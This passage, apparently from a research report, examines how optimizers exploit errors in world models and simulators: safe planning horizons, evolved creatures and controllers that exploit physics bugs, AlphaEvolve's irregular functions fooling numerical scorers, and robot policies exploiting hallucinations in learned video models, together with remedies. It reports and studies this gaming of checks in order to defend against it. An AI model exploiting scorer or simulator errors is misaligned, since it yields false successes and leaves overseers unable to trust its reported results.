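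An operator might try to avoid the theorem by approving only a fixed, finite list of policies. The theorem doesn't apply to such a list because it contains no open set. This approach has some support for reward functions, since Skalse and others showed that for almost any finite list, there is an imperfect reward function that never reverses the order of two policies, although it may rank some as equal when they aren't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for world models.

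Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in only one, and the third never earns it. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can be both imperfect in its ranking and safe. The guarantee for reward functions therefore doesn't carry over. But exploitation is impossible in this counterexample, so it doesn't show that exploitation is inevitable on finite lists. Which finite lists are safe in general remains an open question. A list of actions, such as the million at the start of this section, therefore doesn't protect an operator just by being finite.

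The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that an optimizer will find it, and the reversal may be tiny. If all the policies are truly within £10 of the best, for example, picking the wrong one costs at most £10. The proofs also cover only systems that have finitely many states and actions and whose state the policy can observe, while a real grid has continuous voltages and faults that no sensor detects. The paper leaves such systems to later work and acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

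### How far ahead a model can be trusted

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* separates small reversals from large ones with a tolerance ε, which here no longer means an average error. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the first scores more than ε higher than the second in the model but more than ε lower in the world. With rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 1 is the most that a single step can earn.

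The simulation lemma then rules out large reversals over short horizons. Take a pair that the model and the world rank in opposite ways, each by more than ε. The two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Their sum is also the amount by which the model overrates one policy plus the amount by which it underrates the other, and the lemma limits each of these to B. So a reversal of this size can occur only if B is greater than ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives

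H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most H, which the paper calls the safe horizon. For ε = 1, H = 1 + 1/√δ, so a worst-case error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and one of 0.0001 allows 101. The possible damage rises with the square of the horizon, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

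| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.0001 | 32 steps | 101 steps | 322 steps |
| 0.000001 | 317 steps | 1,001 steps | 3,168 steps |

Planning over an effective horizon of 1,440 one-minute steps, or one day, with a tolerance ε of 1 requires a worst-case error δ below about one in two million. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or two steps. The formula converts a known worst-case error into a planning horizon, but it doesn't provide a way to find that error.

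Staying within the safe horizon doesn't guarantee that the policy the model ranks highest is the best one either. A reversal counts only if both gaps exceed ε, so the model could rank one policy slightly above another that is really better by almost 2ε. This matches the limit of 2B on the loss from choosing the model's top-ranked policy.

The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose one battery is sound, another has a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step, and the model swaps the two. The model then overestimates the value of always using the faulty battery by B and underestimates the value of always using the sound one by B, so it ranks the two plans in the wrong order.

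Most errors do less damage than this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several wrong models of a three-state system with an effective horizon of ten steps, where the policies differ in a single probability. A model with a δ of 0.14 reversed nothing, although the formula allowed a reversal of up to 5.58. A model with a δ of 0.64 produced a reversal of 4.35, while one with a larger δ of 0.81 produced a reversal of only 0.66. So a less accurate model can be less exploitable, depending on where its errors lie. The two exploitable models came from a search through random ones, so these figures don't show how large reversals typically are.

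### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

The safe horizon suggests planning less far ahead when the model is poor. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had already found that this can produce better policies, even when the operator cares about the distant future. They evaluated policies with a discount factor of 0.99 but let the planner use a lower one.

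In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. For each problem they drew many small data sets, each with 5 to 50 runs of ten random steps. They fitted a model to each data set, found the model's best policy for a range of planning discount factors, and measured how much each policy lost in the true problem. On average, the best planning discount factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data they tried, and it rose as the data increased.

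A related test compared each policy's value in the fitted model with its true value. As the planning horizon grew, the value in the model kept improving, while the true value improved at first and then got worse. Someone who looked only at the model would have chosen the longest horizon and seen no sign that the true value had got worse.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A planner that looks only one step ahead has one policy to consider, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As the horizon grows, more policies could be best under some set of transitions. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Errors in the data can therefore make more policies look best when the horizon is longer, much as a longer list of options worsens the optimizer's curse.

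The bound on the loss has two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring the future, which is at most the difference between the true effective horizon and the planning horizon, multiplied by the largest possible reward. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows at least with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the number of samples rises. A longer planning horizon therefore reduces the first part but increases the second. The best planning horizon is usually intermediate, and it lengthens as data accumulate.

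Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when the simulator was accurate but the planner could sample only a limited number of rollouts. In RockSample, a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty, a medium search depth beat both shallow and deep ones. The best depth increased as they raised the number of rollouts from 5,000 to 100,000.

An operator can choose the horizon from the data by fitting the model to one part and checking the resulting policies against a model fitted to the rest. In the experiments, this came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size. But the random actions in the data gave every state and action a chance to appear, so the errors came from small samples. The check can't detect an effect that is missing from all the records, such as the overheating.

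A shorter horizon also leaves out real consequences. A grid controller that looks only 11 minutes ahead is unlikely to save charge at noon for the evening peak. If its batteries run out at seven o'clock, the voltage can fall below the limit even though the model predicted those 11 minutes correctly.

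## Which errors in physics simulators have optimizers exploited?

Physics simulators are based on well-understood laws, but optimizers have exploited two kinds of error in them for more than thirty years. The first is in the equations, which can leave out or misdescribe something in the world. The second arises because the computer only approximates the equations, using finite time steps, finite grids and numbers of limited size.

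Many of the known cases come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of designs, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat this for many generations. They use no information about physics or the simulator's code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose algorithms had surprised them.

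Some of these surprises came from flawed scoring rather than errors in a simulator. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real tower also moves fast while it falls, so the simulated physics was right. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. His swimmers and jumpers, however, did things no real body could do.

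### Energy from time steps

A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. Sims first used Euler's method, the simplest way to do this, which treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step of length Δt:

x_new = x + v·Δt and v_new = v + a·Δt.

This works well if the motion changes little during a step. If a body part reverses direction quickly, each step carries it slightly too far, and these errors can add energy to the motion.

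For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has constant energy, but each Euler step multiplies its simulated energy by 1 + (2π/N)², where N is the number of steps per cycle. With 1,000 steps per cycle, the simulated weight gains about 4% in energy every cycle. With 100 steps it gains 48%, and with ten steps its energy grows about 28-fold.

Sims's simulator was accurate enough for typical motion, but the search found creatures that twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator's errors accumulated and drove these creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. After Sims patched the simulator, creatures swam in ways that obeyed the laws of physics.

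Shorter time steps alone would not have removed this kind of error. In the spring example, the energy gained per swing depends only on the number of steps per swing. If the steps are ten times shorter, a part that twitches ten times faster gains as much energy per swing as before. Shorter steps stop an optimizer from exploiting the error only if something else in the model limits how fast a part can move.

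### Contact between bodies

Collisions are hard to simulate because two bodies that were apart at one step may overlap at the next, and the simulator then has to push them apart. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, the search found some that struck the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted the time step to the robot, using shorter steps for bodies with many cells because it treated them as less stable. The search arrived at robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran in longer steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robots used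 the extra energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

A longer time step can make this error much larger. A cell falling at one meter per second sinks at most one millimeter into the ground during a one-millisecond step, but up to ten millimeters during a ten-millisecond step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so it can return up to 100 times as much energy with the longer step.

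Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size of the robots, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Before these changes, the simulator's accuracy depended on the robot's design. If engineers had measured the simulator's error on large robots, they would have measured it only at short time steps, and the search could then have chosen a body for which the error was much larger.

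Optimizers have also exploited bugs in commercial game engines. In the video game *NERO*, players trained robots by placing walls in their way. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the engine and let them walk straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

### Numbers that overflow

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design the controller for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the controller varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the plane quickly without putting too much force on the plane, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

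Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm and began to suspect the simulator.

A number stored in a fixed amount of memory can overflow if it gets too large. A 16-bit counter, for example, returns to zero when it goes past 65,535. The force calculation in Feldt's simulator could overflow in a similar way, so the simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero. It then gave a perfect score for gentleness to controllers whose braking would have destroyed the plane.

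As the controllers got harsher, the predicted force stayed correct until it reached the limit, then dropped from the highest possible value to the lowest. No number of tests at ordinary forces would have revealed the error.

### Physics that the model leaves out

William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Punch's algorithm returned a very low-energy arrangement in which all the atoms were at the same point.

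Real atoms repel each other strongly when they get too close. A model can describe atoms well at ordinary distances and still give the wrong energy for atoms in the same place. The physicists patched the model to forbid such overlaps, and Punch's team ran the search again. The search found another very low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

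The physicists in this case did want low energy, but the energy model was wrong about which arrangements had it. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless list the case among badly chosen scores, because the model supplied the score. They also describe a lens system, designed by another evolutionary algorithm, that beat earlier designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 meters thick. That design met its formal specification, which didn't limit the size of the lens.

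A larger search can find omissions in a simulator that a smaller one misses. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building.

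The researchers expected this to be the final stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had begun to "surf". A seeker took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, held on to it and rode it to the shelter. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor, because there's nothing outside the crate to push against. In the simulator, an agent's move action applied a force to the agent even when it wasn't touching the ground, so the box it was holding moved too.

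The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter, but the underlying error remained. Teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run away from the play area behind a shield of boxes, even though agents lost ten points for going too far outside it. The first 110 million games included chases, shelters, ramps and locked ramps, but no surfing.

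### Structures that are stiff only on a grid

Engineers use topology optimization to decide where a part such as a bracket should have material. The program divides the available space into small squares and looks for the stiffest arrangement of solid and empty squares that uses a fixed amount of material. A finite-element model estimates the stiffness by calculating how each square deforms when its corners move.

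Early programs often filled whole regions with alternating solid and empty squares, like a checkerboard. A real structure of this kind would be very weak, because solid squares that meet only at their corners would hinge there. In the model, diagonal neighbors share a corner point, so they stay joined. The simplest elements, which have four corner points, can also deform in only a few ways, so the calculation misses some of the ways a real checkerboard would deform. By the mid-1990s, engineers had shown that these restrictions make the pattern look much stiffer than it is.

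A finer grid of the same elements doesn't help, because the checkerboard comes back with smaller squares. Engineers instead use elements with more points, which can bend in more ways, or filters that average each square with its neighbors, which prevents rapid alternation. Filters don't correct the model's error, but they rule out the designs that benefit from it.

### Wings tuned to the conditions tested

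An optimizer can also exploit the choice of test conditions. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. An optimization program adjusted up to 40 features of the shape to reduce drag at a single lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed.

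On this kind of wing, the air separates from the surface and then reattaches, forming a small bubble that causes drag. The program raised a bump on the surface to fill the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump, now in the wrong place, increases the drag. As Drela allowed more changes to the shape, the range of conditions in which the new wing was better shrank almost to nothing.

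He then asked for low drag at two lift coefficients, and the program produced a wing with two bumps. With six lift coefficients, it produced six bumps, each positioned for one of them. Drag was still higher between those coefficients, but by less than before.

The flow simulator also predicted the higher drag whenever Drela ran it at the untested conditions, so it wasn't the source of the error. He attributed the error to the way he had posed the problem. A faster wing showed the same pattern. Its drag fell by 37% at Mach 0.74, the only speed tested, but rose considerably at lower speeds.

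Drela concluded that the number of test conditions must grow in proportion to the number of features that the optimizer can change. Nearly continuous testing would merge the bumps into a smooth surface, but it would take a great deal of computation. Engineers can instead limit how freely the shape may change, at the risk of excluding better wings. A verifier that runs a plan through a fixed list of weather conditions has the same weakness, even if its world model is perfect.

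### AlphaEvolve and numerical checks

Mathematicians have run into similar trouble with much more capable optimizers. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, an automatic scorer runs them, and the next round starts from the best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems.

The first one they attempted asks for a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

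min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Earlier work had found a function that reaches about 0.37 and proved that none can exceed 0.411. The scorer estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function for which the estimates were badly wrong, and so got an impossibly high score.

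A scorer that evaluates a function only at sample points can be wrong about irregular functions. Suppose a program estimates the integral of a function between 0 and 1 by averaging its values at 1,000 points. If the function equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, its integral is 0, but the program's estimate is 1.

Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with limited heights and steps of a fixed width. The integrals of these functions are finite sums, so a search has nothing to exploit between the sample points. This approach improved the known bounds on several related problems. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit checks that tested a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, at only a finite number of points.

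Approximate checks can be safe if a proof accounts for the remaining error. To find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve minimized the total overlap between spheres. The overlap rarely reached exactly zero because of rounding, but once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could show that an exact arrangement existed nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

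Another remedy is to repeat the calculation exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) sought to lower the upper bound on the exponent ω, where multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. The search used floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. It replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that made the check harder to pass, so rounding could not produce a false record.

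Mathematicians can check a result with an exact calculation because that calculation defines what they want to know. Solving the equations exactly would have stopped the twitching swimmers in Sims's simulator, whose speed came from approximation errors, but it would not have stopped the surfing seekers, because the rules of their world allowed an agent to push itself along without touching anything. To find an error in the rules, someone has to compare the simulator with the real world.

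### How many exploits go unnoticed?

Lehman and colleagues used research mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Not all 32 involve faulty simulators, but those that do show how optimizers exploit different kinds of error in different simulators. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the searches that found no exploit.

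This selection could overstate or understate the problem. Researchers are more likely to submit an amusing failure than a dull one. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat such failures as obstacles and fix the bug without publishing it, so many ordinary cases are probably missing.

The AlphaEvolve project is a better starting point for a count because its researchers tried to report every problem they attempted, including the failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, so exploitable checks didn't prevent real progress. But Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many problems AlphaEvolve exploited the scorer on. They give something like a rate only for the first problem, where AlphaEvolve exploited the scorer every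 time.

Any count would also depend on how researchers notice exploits. Sims's swimmers moved impossibly fast. Feldt became suspicious because his controllers were too good too soon. The scores on AlphaEvolve's first problem exceeded a limit that mathematicians had already proved. A swimmer that got only 5% of its speed from integration errors would probably have passed for a good swimmer.

Recognizing an absurd solution can also take expertise. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The algorithm produced layouts that scored very well on a standard criterion in geology, which delighted the experimenters. But the layouts were chaotic piles of angular rocks, and an expert who saw them said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them.

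Strange results can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's system once solved a logic problem with seemingly too few rules, so his team expected to find a bug in the scoring. They tested the solution on every possible input, and it was always correct. It relied on the order in which the software applied its rules. In a problem related to AlphaEvolve's first, the best valid function has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it's hard to plot. You couldn't tell it from the functions that had fooled the scorer by looking at it.

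Projects that check results by a separate method find errors that nobody would have spotted by eye. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, reports apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or defects in the scoring. The researchers recognized these scores as errors with the help of visual analysis.

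*NeuralCert* (2026), a system that searches for mathematical constructions, proposes candidates in floating-point arithmetic and then recalculates them exactly. All but one of the defects found during its development were silent disagreements between the two calculations, and they appeared only in larger or numerically more delicate problems. In one case, a matrix contained only noise, so the program could discard 48 components with no apparent penalty. The exact stage then certified a worthless candidate, because an exact calculation doesn't test whether a candidate was worth proposing.

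No such exact calculation can check a physical design. Someone has to build it and measure it, which nobody was going to do with Sims's swimmers.

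## Do policies trained inside learned world models exploit them too?

Developers can train a policy inside a learned world model, which is fitted to recordings instead of built from laws of physics. For a robot, the model often predicts what the cameras would show after each action, so the policy can fail thousands of times in rollouts without breaking anything.

A learned model makes errors in different situations than a hand-written simulator does. The simulator's equation for gravity applies even to arm positions that nobody has tested, but a neural network has little to constrain its predictions in situations where it has few recordings to learn from. If the recordings mostly show a gripper closing around a cup and lifting it, the network may also predict a lifted cup when the gripper closes just beside it.

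The errors also compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model misplaces a cup by one millimeter at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 5%. The cup is about 13 millimeters off after 10 steps and about 21 centimeters off after 50. By then the model is predicting from a picture unlike anything in its recordings, so its next error is likely to be even larger. A fresh camera image at every step would have kept the error at one millimeter.

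### Monsters that stopped shooting

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early controlled demonstration in *World Models* (2018), using a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, who can only dodge left and right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small policy entirely inside this model.

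In some rollouts, the policy moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball began to form, the policy could make it disappear by moving a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The policy could also read the predicting network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine.

To remedy this, they made the model more random. The second network gives a probability distribution over what comes next, and a temperature setting, τ, controls how widely the program samples from it. They trained a policy at each of several temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

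| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two policies with nearly perfect scores in their models. The policy with the best real score was trained in a model that was harder to survive in than the real game. At τ = 1.30 the model was so unpredictable that the policy learned less.

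The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.10 the network could hardly ever switch from "no fireball" to "fireball", so the monsters failed to shoot no matter what the player did. Almost any policy would have survived in that model, so the search didn't have to find an error. The policy that made fireballs disappear is a clearer case of exploitation, because it had to move in a particular way. The rows also come from five models, one for each temperature, so the table doesn't show a single model ranking two policies in the wrong order.

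### Robots that practice in generated video

Many recent experiments use a vision-language-action model as the policy, a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the banana on the plate" and outputs robot arm movements. It first learns by imitating human demonstrations. To improve it further, researchers can let it practice in a video generator that takes the robot's actions as input.

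*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between predicted and real outcomes when a policy and a model interact in this way. In the paper's example, the generated video shows a successful grasp while the real robot, making the same movements, misses. Such an error in the model leads to exploitation when training rewards the policy for false successes, so that the policy learns to produce more of them.

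Their method has six steps:

1. They run the imitation-trained policy in the real environment and record 1,500 attempts.
2. They train a video generator with about five billion parameters on the recordings. It always sees the first real image of the attempt, which keeps the scene from drifting, along with the most recent frames. During training they add noise to those recent frames so that the generator learns to cope with its own imperfect output.
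3. A small classifier looks at the generated images and decides whether the robot has completed the task. This decision is the reward.
4. The policy practices in the generated video. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs it several times from the same starting point and reinforces the actions from the runs that scored above the group's average.
5. Some of these runs begin from recorded images close to the point where the original policy usually fails. The generator then has fewer steps in which to go wrong before the part that matters.
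6. They run the improved policy in the real environment, record 1,000 more attempts, retrain the generator on them and continue the practice. Other systems, including World-VLA-Loop, also alternate between improving the policy and repairing the model.

Most of the tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, so the "real environment" is a hand-written physics simulator, which makes thousands of trials practical. Each policy began with one demonstration per task. One comparison method, WMPO, also trains policies in a learned video model but uses it as an ordinary simulator. Another, direct training, runs GRPO in the real environment. Every method was limited to 2,500 attempts in the real environment for each group of ten tasks.

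| Success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Direct training | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Both learned models were more useful than using the same real attempts for direct training, because a policy can practice in a model far more than 2,500 times. WMPO also never did worse than imitation alone. If its policies exploited errors in the model, this reduced or canceled the benefit of practice but didn't cause a collapse like the one in Doom.

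### How much of the improvement came from preventing exploitation?

WMPO gained nothing on the Long tasks, which require several actions in sequence. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that a less reliable model can't support learning over long horizons. But direct training, which used no learned model, gained only 0.8 points on the same tasks. When a policy succeeds 14% of the time, all the runs in a group often fail, and GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. WMPO may have had the same difficulty. When the policies started from the full set of demonstrations, WMPO did raise success on the Long tasks slightly, from 85.6% to 87.0%.

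The gap of nearly 19 points between WMPO and WoVR has several possible causes. WoVR's video generator is about four times as large as WMPO's and is more accurate on every measure Jiang and colleagues report. A more accurate model has fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but even a policy that doesn't exploit errors learns more from it. Success rates alone can't separate these two benefits.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of WoVR one at a time and tested it on the Spatial and Object tasks. The full method averaged 82.5%. It averaged 79.7% without the starts near common failures, and 77.5% without the second round of recording, when the same total of 2,500 attempts all came from the original policy. WoVR without the second round was still about 11 points ahead of WMPO, which averaged 66.6% on these tasks, so much of WoVR's lead could come from the larger generator and its design.

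The five-point gain from the second round is the best evidence in these results that training had moved the policy into situations where the model was wrong. Adding 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised success by 1.7 points, compared with 6.7 for 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. The recordings of the improved policy showed what actually happened when the robot did what it had learned to do in the model.

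The training curves are also consistent with exploitation. Before the second round, success in the model could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. After retraining, the two moved more closely together. However, a model can also overestimate a changed policy's success without the policy having learned to exploit the model's errors. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether runs that succeeded only in the model became more common with training.

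WoVR also improved policies on physical robots. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On a less precise arm, the AgileX Piper, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucination limited WMPO's gain on the Piper. However, the Piper's noisier control also makes every task harder, and its three tasks differed from the Franka's.

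### Giving less reward for doubtful video

A cleaner test would keep the video generator fixed and change only how much the policy learns from the generator's doubtful predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close in *HaWMPO*. They built a generator to WoVR's design, trained it once and left it unchanged while the policy practiced.

They then trained a second network to recognize hallucinations. To make its training data, they had the generator predict the results of recorded actions and compared each eight-frame clip with what had really happened. The comparison covered the appearance of objects, their distance from the camera and their motion, together with a general score for image quality. From these they calculated a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The second network learned to estimate H from the generated clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of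 the rollout. It doesn't need a recording of what really happened next, since none exists when a policy is practicing. The reward R for a clip then becomes

(1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success earns 0.85 instead of 1.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success was 48.7% with imitation only, 56.8% with WMPO, 60.9% with WoVR's generator and no penalty, and 63.7% with the penalty. The version without the penalty also lacked WoVR's second round of recording, so these figures don't compare HaWMPO with the full WoVR method. The two papers' figures can't be combined either, because WMPO scored 48.0% on the Object tasks in HaWMPO's tests and 65.4% in WoVR's, a difference larger than most of the effects discussed here.

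The penalty raised success by about three points on average, but its effect varied widely between groups of tasks. At the end of training, it had raised success by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object, but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal. A stronger penalty, with α = 1, raised success on Goal to 66.2%, compared with 64.0% without any penalty. Chen and colleagues found this by trying different values of α and measuring real success, so an operator who can't test policies in the real environment wouldn't know which value to use.

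Image quality is a poor guide to these errors. Chen and colleagues had human annotators label 50 generated clips, of which 18 were marked as hallucinated. When a hallucinated clip was paired with a faithful one, the trained detector identified the hallucinated clip about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips in this small sample tended to look better than the faithful ones.

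A humanoid robot also did better with the penalty, succeeding in 32 of 40 trials compared with 29 of 40 with WoVR, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Any penalty on uncertainty raises the question of whether the policy will eventually learn to fool the detector too.

### Optimism that grows over a long task

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended WoVR to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. In the hardest task, packing a phone, a two-armed robot moves the base of a box into position, puts the phone in it, picks up the lid and closes the box. This takes about 700 control steps, or 70 seconds.

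Two tests on recorded attempts measured how errors build up. In the first, the generator predicted each attempt from its first image to its end. In the second, it started again from a real image at the beginning of each of the four stages. The restarts kept its estimates closer to the truth, while without them it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. In one long rollout, objects drifted out of place or disappeared.

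These predictions were too optimistic even though they followed recorded attempts and no optimizer chose actions for their success in the model. Compounding error can therefore make a model overrate plans even without search. Search can add to this by selecting the plans the model overrates most.

Shorter rollouts helped only when practice time was divided equally among the stages of the task. The imitation-trained robot packed the phone in 6 of 20 trials. Practice from the start of the task, with a reward only for finishing, raised this to 10, and rewards for each stage raised it to 11. When practice started at the beginning of individual stages, with equal time for each, the robot succeeded in 15 trials. But when it practiced each stage only as often as full runs had reached it, it succeeded in just 4, fewer than before practice. Both versions used the same model and the same short rollouts,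 so the difference came from how the practice time was divided.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the model much better. On two tasks in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, they kept the starting policy, reward and training algorithm the same and changed only the environment where the policy trained. The figures below are success rates from random starting positions.

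| Where the policy practiced | Adjust bottle (%) | Click bell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Ctrl-World, an earlier video model | 76.6 | 78.5 |
| WoVR's model, with three cameras | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| WoVR+'s model | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| The true environment, without a budget limit | 94.5 | 98.8 |

The last row shows what the algorithm can achieve when the environment contains no model errors. Policies trained in the best learned model scored about 3 points lower on one task and 5 lower on the other, while those trained in Ctrl-World scored about 18 and 20 points lower. These differences include everything that can go wrong in a learned model, so the loss from exploitation alone should be smaller. The tasks were also short and simple, and nobody could calculate the last row for a system that is too dangerous or expensive to practice on.

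Training policies in the WoVR+ model raised their average success on six physical robot tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task. Success in the model also correlated strongly with success on the robot (0.97 over six combinations of task and policy). But a high correlation over six cases doesn't show that the model is accurate for the policy an optimizer picks, for the same reason that a small average error doesn't.

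### Short plans and fresh observations

A planner can also use a learned model for only a few steps at a time. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested such a planner on 24 simulated control tasks. An existing policy proposes five short sequences of actions, and the planner adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted reward. The planner then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. It looks only three steps ahead and uses a separate learned estimate for the value of later steps.

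Prediction errors can compound for only three steps before a real observation replaces the prediction. In a test on four of the tasks, planning raised a humanoid's score from 2,117 to 4,348 on reaching a point with its hand and from 458 to 531 on running. It made no clear difference on a balancing task. On a button-pressing task, the success rate fell from 100% to 67%, though this average comes from only three trained models.

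The planner also subtracts a small penalty when its value estimates disagree. Most of the gains didn't come from this penalty, since the reaching score was still 4,239 without it. Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's limited role to the models' small value errors in this test. Planning further ahead sometimes lowered performance, and they suggest that the model may be inaccurate beyond the horizon used in its training.

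A short horizon shifts part of the problem to the value estimate. If that estimate is too high in an unfamiliar situation, even a three-step plan can lead there. Spieler and Behnke cite earlier work that found that TD-MPC2, one of the systems they built on, overestimates values.

Training over long horizons in a learned model can also succeed. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practiced only inside that model. Finding diamonds in the real game takes a long chain of gathering and crafting, and Dreamer 4 did it in 0.7% of its attempts. The training also penalized the policy for moving away from one that imitated the human players, so the result doesn't show what an unrestricted search would have found.

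### Better policies can still have false predictions

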